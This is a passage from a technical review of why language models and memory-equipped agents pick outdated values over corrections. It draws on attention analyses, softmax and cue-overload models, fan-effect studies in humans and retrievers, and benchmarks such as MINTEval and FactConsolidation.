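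They also tried the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, training one classifier on its last hidden state and another on its output scores. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, they found no detectable difference between the two classifiers. The samples were small, but the result suggests caution about using a probe to conclude that the last step discarded the information.

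*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to contradict the 84.8%. The study tested eight models on dialogues about bookings and similar services. After a user changed a value, probes could read the old value at its original mention with 87–90% accuracy and the new one at its own mention with 89–94%. But just before the model acted, a probe's accuracy at identifying which of the two was current was only 48–58%, where chance is 50%.

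The timing of the measurement probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues read the hidden state after a question that names the variable. Dokme and Heck read it before the model had written the name of the field it was about to fill in. When they supplied that name, accuracy at reading the field's value rose from 18–31% to 62–94%. Models may look up each value only when they need it, rather than keep a list of current values. A probe can also miss what a model can do, since three of the larger models chose correctly on 76–82% of the items that the probe got wrong.

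Dokme and Heck then blocked the model's access to the old mention. This lowered the old value's log-probability relative to the new one by 14.7 on average when the old value was still current, and by 6.3 after the user had replaced it. An update therefore weakens the old mention's influence but doesn't remove it. Four turns after an update, half of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one.

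### Where the attention goes

A model reads earlier text through many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. For each head, Guo and colleagues added up the attention on old values and on the current value, and calculated the old-value share:

ρ = *A*(old) / (*A*(old) + *A*(current))

In Qwen2.5-7B, after an adjustment for prompt length, the average share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Five models shifted attention towards old values when a dialogue contained a conflicting update, compared with an equally long dialogue without one. But they did so even when they answered correctly, so the shift alone can't explain the wrong answers.

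To look for causes, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed and wrote a second version of each, which Qwen answered correctly. The second version had the same values in the same places, but the earlier lines assigned their values to other variables. The researchers then copied one part of the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how much this closed the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model preferred the current value to the old one.

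- Hidden states in late layers restored 78%, while those in early and middle layers restored nothing.
- The keys of the old lines restored 49%. A key is the vector that a head compares with the question to work out how relevant a line is.
- The key of the current line made the error worse, by 21%.

The model seems to pick an old value mostly because the old lines match the question well, and much less because of any damage to the new line. This is partly expected, since a line about a different variable matches the question less well. The result from the late layers is more informative because it suggests that the model settles on the wrong value near the end of its computation.

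Guo and colleagues could test individual heads exhaustively only in Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of the model's old-value errors, compared with 9% for random heads from the same layers. They also replaced the update's key with one from a successful run. This fixed 93% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came in between. At least in this model, later text can cause an error even when the update was processed correctly. The larger models they tried made too few errors on this task to repeat the analysis.

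### Repeating an old value near the question

In half of the CICM dialogues, the user mentions the old value again shortly before the final question. Qwen gave an old value in 84.8% of these dialogues and in 14.5% of the others. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the user says they are "still thinking about" the old option, which a reasonable listener might take as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current, Qwen's rate fell to 25.5% and GPT-4o's fell from 19% to zero.

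A cleaner test kept that explicit wording and changed only the position of the sentence mentioning the old value. Qwen gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the sentence was far from the question and 36.7% of the time when it was nearby. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position. So a weaker model can return a value that the text has just described as out of date, apparently because it appeared recently.

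Instructions meant to clear up the confusion can backfire too. When the question included a note that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates, Qwen's old-value answers rose slightly, from 84.8% to 87.3%. Wang and Sun saw a similar effect, where an instruction to forget seemed to draw attention to the values just before it. If the operations agent runs on a small model, a closing reminder that "db-3 is no longer in use" may work less well than "the database is on db-5".

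### How old values add up

Guo and colleagues explain the effect of many updates with a much simpler model than any they tested. It has a single attention layer, looks only at the lines that assign the variable in question, and copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value *c* has score *s*_c and the *k* old values have scores *s*₁ to *s*_k, then:

P(*c*) = exp(*s*_c/*T*) / (exp(*s*_c/*T*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)), where *j* runs from 1 to *k*

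This is softmax, the usual attention formula, with an added temperature *T* that controls how sharply it favours high scores. If *T* = 1, the current value has a score of 2 and every old value has a score of 1, then the current value contributes *e*² ≈ 7.39 and each old value contributes *e* ≈ 2.72.

| Old values (*k*) | Calculation | Chance of the current value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) | 73% |
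| 3 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 8.15) | 48% |
| 10 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 27.18) | 21% |

The current value's score is the same in every row. Its chances fall only because the old values together take more of the weight.

If all the old values have the same score *s*_o, the formula simplifies:

ln [P(*c*) / (1 − P(*c*))] = (*s*_c − *s*_o)/*T* − ln *k*

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which fall linearly with ln *k*. Each doubling of the number of old values lowers them by about 0.69. When accuracy is near 50%, a doubling lowers it by roughly 17 percentage points. The predicted accuracy curve resembles the log-linear curves that Wang and Sun found only in the middle of the range, because it levels off near 100% and near zero instead of continuing in a straight line.

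The formula also fits the finding that long prompts without updates stay easy. Unrelated lines take weight from the current and old values in equal proportion, so the odds between them don't change.

The gap between the current value's score and the old values' scores has to grow with the logarithm of the number of old values to hold accuracy steady. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves this for attention in general. *Softmax is not Enough* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if scores are bounded, attention must eventually spread out over everything as the number of items grows. Lowering the temperature as items accumulate has the same effect as widening the gap. In one experiment in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), the best fixed temperature for tables of 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, while a temperature that fell with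 the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size up to 364.

This account treats the model as a single layer, and real models differ from that idealisation in important ways. The biggest problem is that Guo and colleagues mostly had their models give the most likely answer instead of sampling one at random. In the example with ten old values, the current value has 21% of the weight and each old one has about 8%. A model that picks the value with the most weight would be right every time, however many old values there were. For the model to make an error, either an old value has to get more weight than the current one, or later layers have to combine the old values somehow.

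Measurements in Pythia-160M suggest that an old value's score does sometimes overtake the current value's. In one influential head, the current value scored on average 1.70 above the best old value when the model answered correctly, and 0.26 below it when the model gave an old value. If scores vary like this from prompt to prompt, each extra old value adds another chance that an old value will score highest. When the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, picking the top score gives exactly the probabilities in the formula. So the formula may be roughly right, but for a different reason from the one it is based on.

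Qwen's results allow a rough check. Going from two old values to eight should lower the log-odds of a correct answer by ln 4, or 1.39. In 80-line prompts, accuracy fell from 70% to 38%, a drop of 1.34 in log-odds, which is close to the prediction. In 20-line prompts, it fell from 91% to 51%, a drop of 2.27, which is much larger than predicted, so the gap between the scores must also have shrunk as updates accumulated. The old values can't all have had equal scores either, since Qwen picked recent ones more often.

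The newest line doesn't automatically score highest. Many models encode position by rotating the vectors they compare, and Guo and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee newer lines a higher score. In their example with a single rotation that repeats every ten positions, a current value one position back beats an old one five positions back by about 6 to 1. When both are five positions further back, the odds reverse. Real models combine many rotations and can favour recent lines, but only by learning to. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) proposes a form of attention that always picks the latest match. Ordinary transformers in the same study, trained on a recall task, gave the latest of four values only 53% of the probability on average.

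### The same rule in a model of human recall

Psychologists arrived at nearly the same formula decades earlier. Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981), in *Search of Associative Memory*, proposed a model of human recall known as SAM. A person searches memory with a cue *Q*, and each step of the search samples one stored memory. The chance of sampling memory *i* is the strength of its link to the cue, divided by the total strength of all the links:

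P(*i*) = *S*(*Q*, *i*) / Σⱼ *S*(*Q*, *j*)

If each strength is exp(*s*/*T*), this ratio rule is the softmax formula. When a person uses two cues together, SAM multiplies the cues' strengths, which is the same as adding their scores. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory Search* (2025) describes a related model of human memory search that uses the exponential form directly.

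*A Model for Interference and Forgetting* (Mensink and Raaijmakers, 1988) applied SAM to the AB–AC design. In the table–river and table–candle example, the cues are the word "table" and the person's present context, meaning their surroundings, mood and thoughts. This context drifts over time. Soon after the second list, it still matches the context in which they learned "candle". Later the match weakens and "river" interferes more. The model reproduces both proactive and retroactive interference without assuming that new learning erases old. Both memories survive and the search sometimes finds the wrong one, much as a language model sometimes picks the old value when both values are in its context window.

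The resemblance is limited to the sampling rule. SAM has a second stage, recovery, in which the person tries to reconstruct the word from the sampled memory. Recovery succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−*S*), where *S* is the total strength of the memory's links to the cues. A weak memory can therefore fail even without competitors, whereas text in a context window doesn't fade like that.

In SAM, people can also try again when they retrieve the wrong memory, and Mensink and Raaijmakers allowed four tries per question. Someone with a 21% chance of finding the right memory on each try, who recognised and rejected the wrong ones, would find it within four tries a little over 60% of the time. A language model that answers immediately can't retry. A reasoning model can write out several candidates and check which came last. This may be why GPT-5 did so well with 256 old values, but nobody has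 tested that explanation.

### Redirecting attention

If a model still has the current value but picks an old one, shifting its attention toward the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues call this shift attention routing. They add a bias β to the attention scores of the current value and subtract it from those of the old values, in selected heads at the last position of the prompt. In the one-layer example with ten old values, β = 2 would raise the chance of a correct answer from 21% to 94%.

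They tested two versions on 960 dialogues not used for tuning. The fixed version always applies the same bias. The adaptive version applies just enough bias to reach a target ratio of attention, about 55 to 1 in favour of the current value for most models. For comparison, they also tested a plain reminder that states the current value just before the question.

| Model | No help | Routing | Reminder |
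|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (adaptive) | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (adaptive) | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (adaptive) | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B (adaptive) | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B (adaptive) | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed) | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

Adaptive routing corrected most old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Biasing random heads or random positions gave no such gains. This is the best evidence that attention can control which value the model outputs. It doesn't prove that misdirected attention caused the original errors, because a strong enough change to attention can override a fault elsewhere in the model.

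Routing is awkward in practice because a separate program must first find the current value, using known variables, values and sentence patterns, and that program could answer the question itself. Routing also needs labelled examples for tuning and access to the model's internals, so engineers can't use it on a closed model. The reminder needs the same program but no internal access, and it worked better in all three Qwen models and in Mistral. If the operations agent already has a reliable record of the current host, the sensible first step is to put that record into the prompt.

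Llama-3.1-8B still answered wrong about a third of the time when a reminder stated the right answer just before the question. Repeating the current value helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a small model will use it.

### Whether to call it working memory capacity

Working memory lets a person hold a few things in mind and use them, such as the digits of a telephone number while dialling. Wang and Sun infer from their tests that models have a single limited capacity, which they compare to working memory. They argue that this capacity is separate from the length of the context window. They define it as resistance to interference, so they don't claim that models run out of storage.

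Dongyu Gong has studied the question in three papers, and his explanation has changed. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, used the N-back task, which involves reading a stream of letters and reporting whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. ChatGPT got worse as *N* grew, as people do, and Gong, Wan and Wang suggested that its working memory has a similar limit. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained small transformers on the task and linked the limit to attention spreading over more letters.

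Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, then tested that explanation in 15 pretrained models and found little support for it. When a model missed a match, the attention heads that contributed most attended to the wrong position only 7–16% of the time. Sharpening their attention raised *d′*, a measure of how well the model tells matches from non-matches, by only about 0.05, while blurring the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. On this evidence, the models usually attend to the right letter, but other letters then corrupt the decision.

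This seems to differ from Guo and colleagues' account, in which attention goes to the wrong line. But Gong also looked at false alarms, where a model reports a match because the same letter appeared one place too early or too late. These resemble old-value errors, since the content matches and only the position is wrong. In 91–96% of them, attention favoured a neighbouring position over the correct one. Sharpening wouldn't help there, because it would concentrate attention on the wrong letter. The two studies may describe different stages of the same difficulty, and neither finds that the model has lost the information.

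"Capacity" is therefore a misleading word if it suggests a fixed number of slots. Changing the wording and placement of one sentence changed Qwen's error rate severalfold while the number of old values stayed the same, and routing raised accuracy without giving any model more room. Gong also trained two-layer transformers on the N-back task, and their performance didn't decline between 1-back and 6-back. This suggests that the pretrained models' limit on this task is not inherent to transformers, and that training must account for much of it.

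The term is reasonably defensible. Gong, Wan and Wang point out that psychologists don't agree on why human working memory is limited either, and one prominent theory attributes the limit to the control of attention instead of to storage. On that theory, the comparison with models is fairly close. But it still doesn't give a number that carries over from one task to another, as GPT-5's very different results with one variable and with 46 show.

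## Cue overload when many memories answer to one cue

In the tests so far, the current value was always in the context window, and the model only had to pick it out. An agent with a memory store can fail earlier, because its search may not bring the right record into the window. Research on how people use cues suggests when this should happen.

Watkins and Watkins proposed the cue-overload principle in 1975. Margaret Gardiner's *Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle* (1983) describes findings that it explains. People recall a smaller share of a long list than of a short one, because "the last list" is the cue for more words. They do better when the words fall into categories, because "fruit" covers fewer words than "the list". The principle also explains release from proactive interference, because a switch from fruit to animals supplies a new cue that covers only a few words.

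Gardiner also criticizes the principle for not specifying which cue a person will use, which lets researchers explain almost any result afterwards. They can attribute poor recall to an overloaded cue and good recall to people using a different one, so a fair test has to fix the cue in advance.

One of Gardiner's own experiments comes close. Sixteen students studied six words from one category, such as trees. They then copied out a second list of six or twelve words, from either the same category or a different one, and tried to recall the first list.

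| Category of the second list | Recall after copying 6 words | Recall after copying 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Different | 67.7% | 65.1% |

Six extra words lowered recall by 12 points when they shared the cue and by less than three when they didn't. The 12-point drop was statistically significant, but with so few people, the difference between the two drops was not. Overload may not be the only cause. Students who copied words from the same category wrongly "recalled" 65 of them, compared with 9 in the other condition, so they also had trouble telling the two lists apart. In later experiments, Gardiner found that the principle did not hold when the words differed in how typical they were of their category. Recall depends on how strongly each memory is linked to the cue as well as on how many memories share it.

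### The fan effect and the ACT-R rule

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson measured something similar with facts instead of word lists. Participants learned 26 sentences such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person appeared in one to three places, and each place held one to three people. Participants then judged whether test sentences were among the 26. The more facts they had learned about a person or place, the longer they took. This slowdown, called the fan effect, occurred whether the right answer was yes or no.

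ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that Anderson developed, explains the effect with a simple rule. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, write it as follows:

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ, where *S*ⱼᵢ = *S* − ln(fanⱼ)

- *A*ᵢ is the activation of memory *i*. Higher activation means quicker and more reliable recall.
- *B*ᵢ is the memory's base level, which is higher for memories that a person has used recently or often, whatever the question.
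- *W*ⱼ is the attention given to cue *j*. A fixed total is split equally among the cues in the question.
- *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from cue *j* to memory *i*.
- *S* is the greatest strength a link can have.
- fanⱼ is the number of facts attached to cue *j*.

If the cue "database" has one fact attached, the link has its full strength, *S*. With five facts, each link has strength *S* − 1.61, and with 20 it has *S* − 3.00. Since exp(*S* − ln *f*) = exp(*S*)/*f*, the rule divides exp(*S*) equally among the *f* facts. The − ln *f* term has the same form as the − ln *k* term that appeared when *k* old values competed for a model's attention.

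A second cue can make up for some of the loss. A question might mention both "database", with 20 facts attached, and "Tuesday's outage", with one. If the total attention is 1, each cue gets half, and together they contribute *S* − 1.50, compared with *S* − 3.00 from "database" alone.

The rule doesn't include the total number of memories, so retrieval should get worse as more records share a cue, not as the store grows. An operations agent with 10,000 notes should find the database host easily if only three of them are about the database, but an agent with 50 notes should struggle if 40 of them are. Some evidence from humans supports the prediction that a larger store doesn't itself make retrieval worse. According to Cao and colleagues, longer lists seem to make recognition worse, but the effect shrinks or disappears when researchers control for delay and attention.

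### Twenty matches for five places

A similarity search works the same way. Suppose 20 notes match the request "Where is the database?" equally well, only one of them names db-5, and the software returns five. If nothing else separates them, the db-5 note has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of being returned. With ten matching notes the chance would be 50%, and with 40 it would be 12.5%. Adding 10,000 notes about invoices would not change these odds, because none of them would score high enough to be returned. If a question needs two particular notes out of the 20, the chance of getting both is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5%.

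Real scores rarely tie, so an agent that repeats a search in the same words will normally get the same five notes. The 25% is an average over many notes or many wordings. For any one wording, the db-5 note is either always returned or always missed.

A newer note has no advantage in a similarity search, because its vector depends only on its text. Suppose the oldest note reads "The database is on db-1" and has a similarity score of 0.83. The newest reads "Moved Postgres off db-4 after the disk fault, now on db-5" and scores 0.78. The old note ranks higher because its wording is closer to the request. Writing a date in each note may not help much, since the request contains no date to match.

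In ACT-R's terms, plain similarity search has the part of the rule that depends on cues but lacks the base level, *B*ᵢ. A designer can add something like it:

score = similarity + 0.1 × exp(−age in days / 30)

If the db-1 note is 90 days old and the db-5 note is three days old, their scores rise to 0.835 and 0.870 respectively, so the db-5 note now ranks first. Copying ACT-R's base level exactly would be riskier because it also rises with use, and the agent may have looked up db-1 more often than any later host.

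Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026), in *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, describe an agent that seems to have failed in this way. A small model tried to solve biology problems using stored notes. Whenever it failed, a larger model added notes and the small one tried again. The first 27 problems took about three rounds each and left 188 notes in the store. The agent was still failing on the 28th after 150 rounds, and the researchers stopped the experiment. They report that the search increasingly failed to retrieve new notes, and attribute this to the fan effect.

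The case fits the prediction because the store was tiny, with only 188 notes. The software looked notes up by the goal and situation they applied to, and every problem began with the same goal, solving the question, so many notes probably had similar keys. Adding more notes for the same situation would only have made the competition worse. But this was a single run, and Moon and colleagues didn't measure how many notes competed for each search. The agent also sometimes retrieved entirely irrelevant notes, which the fan effect doesn't predict.

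### People and search systems at the same fan

In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) directly compared people with search systems. They had 112 people study 60 sentences like Anderson's, with a fan of one, two or four. After two minutes of arithmetic, the participants judged 120 sentences as old or new.

They also tested three retrievers, the programs that search a store. Dense passage retrieval (DPR) represents each text as one vector, much like the similarity search above. ColBERTv2 compares texts in finer detail. HippoRAG links the people, places and things in the texts into a graph and searches along the links. Its design takes ideas from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Each retriever received a person's name and had to rank the target sentence first.

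| Fan | People | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | not tested | 44.7% |

Between fan 1 and fan 4, people's accuracy fell by 19 points and DPR's fell by 36. There is no equivalent human result for DPR's 44.7%, so comparing it with people's 71.8% would exaggerate the gap.

Even at the same fan, the comparison favours people, because they could get half the answers right by guessing, while a retriever that picked at random among four sentences about the same person would be right only a quarter of the time. The usual correction for guessing, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), gives about 44% for both people and DPR at fan 4. This correction is rough because the two tasks are quite different, but after applying it there is little evidence that people cope better than DPR at fan 4.

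If four sentences mention the same lawyer (fan 4), the lawyer's name alone can't show which one is the target. Even an excellent retriever should then rank the target first only about 25% of the time, and 12.5% at fan 8, but DPR did so 58.2% and 44.7% of the time. Something other than the name must have favoured the target, and the paper doesn't explain what.

The formula that Guo, Wu and Yiu fit to the results adapts the ACT-R rule:

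*d′*(*f*) = *d′*₀ − (α/σ) ln *f*

Here *f* is the fan, *d′* measures how well a person or system tells the target from its competitors, *d′*₀ is its value at fan 1, and the slope α/σ is how steeply *d′* falls as fan increases. They report slopes of 0.41 for people, 0.44 for HippoRAG, 0.53 for ColBERTv2 and 0.67 for DPR. They say that people are clearly less sensitive to fan than DPR, but not clearly less sensitive than HippoRAG or ColBERTv2.

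These slopes don't match the rest of the data. People's reported *d′* values are 2.84, 2.21 and 1.67 at fan 1, 2 and 4. The slope from the first to the last is (2.84 − 1.67) / ln 4, or 0.84, about twice the published 0.41. The accuracies don't fit either. The paper converts *d′* to accuracy with the formula Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a slope of 0.41, people should have scored about 87% at fan 4, but they scored 71.8%. With a slope of 0.67, DPR should have scored about 81% at fan 8, but it scored 44.7%. Until someone has checked the formula, it isn't a reliable way to forecast how a memory store will behave as it fills up.

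Both people and DPR became less accurate as fan increased, and they made more errors when competitors were similar to the target. People wrongly accepted a competitor 8% of the time when it had little in common with the target and 23% of the time when it was very similar. For DPR, the rates were 12% and 41%. These results support the prediction that the number of similar records matters, but they don't test whether the size of the store does.

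### The fan effect inside a language model

A similar problem can arise among facts in the context window. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) were the first to look for it in language models, in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They gave two small open models, Mistral and SOLAR, 26 facts arranged as in Anderson's experiment and asked whether particular pairings were in the list. When a pairing was absent, the models gave the answer "absent" a lower probability if the person appeared in many other facts. When the pairing was present, the number of facts the person appeared in made no reliable difference.

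Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can find a listed fact directly, but can only infer that a fact is absent when it fails to find it. They compare this with searching a deck for a card, where finding the card settles the matter but not finding it leaves some doubt. They caution that the effect may be too weak to cause wrong answers.

Cao and colleagues later found a similar pattern that did cause wrong answers. With 32 facts about people and places, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% at fan 1 to 91.5% at fan 2. They then asked 9,800 questions using invented names for objects and locations, with fans as high as 20. The model correctly recognised 97.0% of the studied pairs at fan 1 and 98.8% at fan 20, but it also accepted 16.9% of false pairings of familiar names at fan 1 and 52.5% at fan 20.

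ACT-R's rule doesn't predict this, because under that rule the links to the studied facts themselves should weaken. Cao and colleagues argue that the results fit global-matching models better. In those models, a test item's familiarity is the sum of its similarity to everything in memory, so a false pairing of two names that each appear in many facts can score highly.

The human evidence is mixed on whether correct recognition falls as fan increases. In a 1983 study by Reder and Ross, people's false acceptances rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, but correct recognition did not fall consistently, a pattern much like GPT-4.1's. In a 1977 study by Wickelgren and Corbett, false acceptances rose from 3% at fan 1 to 7% at fan 2, and correct recognition fell from 98% to 90%.

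The figures for fan 20, the highest level, need some caution. Each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, and at fan 20 the model had studied all 400 possible pairs. Any false pair at that level must have included a name from another level, or else it was a pair the model had studied. But false acceptances began to rise at fan 3, where many pairs were still unstudied, so the trend doesn't depend on the fan 20 result.

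False acceptances also rose during the test, from 13% among the earliest questions to 65% among the latest. Earlier questions stayed in the context window, and half of them mentioned the same names in false pairings, so the number of mentions per name grew along with the text. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rise came from the added mentions or from length alone, which should have no effect under the cue-overload prediction.

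This suggests that if the operations agent's notes link forty services to a dozen hosts in many combinations, the agent will probably confirm a true statement about which service runs where. But it may also agree when an engineer says "payments runs on db-4, doesn't it?" even if payments has never run there. Asking "which host does payments run on?" would probably be safer, although Cao and colleagues didn't test open questions like that.

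### Agents whose records keep changing

*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on histories in which facts change repeatedly. Its 15,600 questions cover four kinds of material: simple facts about people who move around and pick things up (from an older test called bAbI), long dialogues with a user whose preferences change, successive versions of Wikipedia articles, and the change histories of software projects. The histories average 86 updates and 138,800 tokens, and the longest has 1.8 million tokens. Human checkers judged 95.6% of a sample of the Wikipedia and software questions valid.

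Some questions ask for a single fact, usually the latest value. Others ask for an earlier value, such as the one two edits ago, and the rest require several records, for example to count changes or put them in order. Lee and colleagues tested seven systems: one that put the whole history in the context window, two retrievers (a plain similarity search and HippoRAG), and four agents that write and manage their own memories.

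The average accuracy was 27.9%, and the best system, MemAgent, reached 33.4%. Systems answered 47.5% of the simple single-fact questions correctly, 21.0% of those about earlier values, and 26.5% of those that needed several records. These are the scores for the plain similarity search, which returned five records at a time:

| Material | Simple questions | Earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI facts | 66.7% | 16.7% |
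| Dialogues | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Wikipedia versions | 36.7% | 30.2% |
| Software changes | 81.5% | 30.1% |

The high score for simple questions about software may reflect low cue load. One example question is who first added a particular test file to the project. A full file name probably appears in few records, so it is a good cue. "The article two edits ago" is a poor cue because nearly a hundred versions of the same article match it about equally well, and their text barely differs.

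Lee and colleagues also traced the wrong answers on the Wikipedia material. Across four systems, the retrieved records or stored notes contained the necessary evidence in only 58.3% of cases. Errors the answering model made despite having the evidence lowered the score by another 25.2 points. Search and note-taking therefore caused more failures than the model's reading did.

Giving the model the whole history scored poorly in the main results, at 21.0%, but that model could read only 65,000 tokens, less than half an average history. When Lee and colleagues gave the whole history to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger model that can read a million tokens, it beat every retrieval and memory system and scored over 80% on questions about a single value. Changing the model made little difference to the retrieval and memory systems. If a history fits in the model's context window, giving the model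 all of it may work better than searching it.

Three further results bear on whether the harm comes from similar records or from the sheer number of records, but none settles the question. On the bAbI facts, accuracy fell in every system as more facts arrived. With at most 10 facts, the whole-history approach scored 98% and similarity search 70%. With 81 or more, they scored 44% and 26%. But these stories have few characters and objects, so almost every new fact increases both the total number of facts and the number that share an existing cue.

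The same test casts doubt on how well HippoRAG resists interference. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 6%, the steepest drop of all, although Guo, Wu and Yiu had found it almost as resistant to fan as people are. Its results are inconsistent even within MINTEval, since it beat the whole-history approach on every type of bAbI question in the main evaluation but did far worse here. The general decline is believable, but the test doesn't reliably rank the systems.

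In the second result, Lee and colleagues added dates to the bAbI facts and to the questions about earlier values. Accuracy then fell much less as the questions reached further back. Cue overload predicts this, since a date picks out one record among many. But dates also make the task easier by letting the model look up the matching line instead of counting back through the story to find, for example, Daniel's sixteenth most recent location.

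The third result goes against the prediction. Lee and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences between the bAbI facts, some in the same simple style and some from novels. For similarity search, the sentences from novels did more harm, even though they had less in common with the facts. The most likely explanation is that the test varied style more than cue load. Lee and colleagues had removed any inserted sentence with the same subject and object as a real fact, so the similar sentences didn't compete directly with the facts. The search also handled bAbI in chunks of about 15 facts, and a few lines from a novel may have made a chunk's vector represent its facts less precisely. Still, the result shows that unrelated text can do harm when the software stores it with the facts.

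The number of similar records may also be too crude a measure of interference. *When Memories Collide*, a study of agents that move from one subject area to another, found that a minority of stored items causes most of the interference. So two stores with the same number of matching notes could perform quite differently. Gardiner similarly found that typical and untypical words load a cue differently.

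Agents also add to cue overload when they insert new memories instead of revising old ones. MINTEval includes two systems, AtomMem and Mem-α, that choose whether to insert, modify or delete each memory. Insertions made up 88% of AtomMem's operations and 66% of Mem-α's, even though many of the updates were small revisions of stored memories. Lee and colleagues suggest that the systems process large chunks of text and overlook small differences from what is already stored. An operations agent that did the same would write a new note after each move of the database, adding another record that matches the same question.

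## When retrieval returns both an outdated fact and its correction

An agent can retrieve the correct record and still act on an outdated one. Suppose the operations agent looks up the database host and gets two notes, one that lists db-3 and a later one that lists db-5. The agent will use the correct host only if the model relies on the later note.

Many tests of this situation use FactConsolidation, a task from the benchmark MemoryAgentBench. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built it from an older dataset that pairs true facts with rewritten versions that contradict them. The model reads a numbered list in which the rewritten version always comes after the true one, and the prompt includes the rule that a larger number means a newer fact. If the list first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of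 Figaro* and later gives Thomas Kyd, the right answer is Kyd. The lists run from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. Single-hop questions need one fact, and multi-hop questions need a chain of them, such as the place where somebody's spouse died.

The right fact is often easy to retrieve. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that six memory systems all had the right answer among their top ten results for every single-hop question. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that keeps the newest statement about each fact and uses no language model. It answered 94% of the single-hop questions. They also ran an agent that combined a keyword search with GPT-4o mini. On 496 of the 800 questions, the search returned every statement the program had used, but the agent answered only 262 of those correctly.

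Single-hop scores are better evidence than multi-hop scores, which are more affected by errors in the answer key. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions, 60 of them multi-hop, whose official answer depends on a statement that a later one overwrote. In one case, the list gives India's capital as New Delhi and then as Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. A model that follows the rule and uses the later statement loses marks on these questions.

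### An old fact does more harm than an unrelated one

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, studied what happens after the search succeeds. They used the shortest list, which has 455 statements and 100 single-hop questions. For 74 of the questions, the list also contains an older, conflicting statement. A keyword search ranked the statements, and the software passed the best matches to Qwen2.5-7B in their original order, up to a set number of tokens.

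| Token limit | Average statements | All questions | Old version exists | No old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The evidence always included the newest statement, so the model always had the answer. The old statement was already there at the 64-token limit, and larger limits only added more text around the two versions.

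On a list of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512. All 18 answers that changed from right to wrong changed to the old value, and accuracy didn't fall on questions that had no old value. CICM similarly found that longer prompts did harm only when there were old values to confuse with the new one.

To isolate the effect of the old statement, Poikarayil and colleagues then gave the model four statements for each of the 74 questions. In one version, these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

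| Model | Newest and three unrelated | Newest, old and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

The prompt for both models included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. All 50 wrong answers were the old value, but this is weak evidence of proactive interference because the context contained almost no other plausible wrong answer. The drop in accuracy, which proactive interference predicts, is stronger evidence.

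The comparison is imperfect because the unrelated statements shared no content words with the question, so the swap changed the topic of one statement as well as its age. A stricter control would use a statement about *The Marriage of Figaro* that doesn't name its author.

Both models also come from the same family, and Qwen3 ran with reasoning turned off. Other papers do provide some evidence. On the same short list, *TEPA* (2026) reports 58% for a store that kept every version of a fact and 89% for one that kept only the latest. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found that dropping old versions before the model read them helped GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by a wide margin on single-hop questions. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), a method that retires old facts beat the better of two rival methods by 14 to 26 points on FactConsolidation across three models, although the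 methods also differ in other ways.
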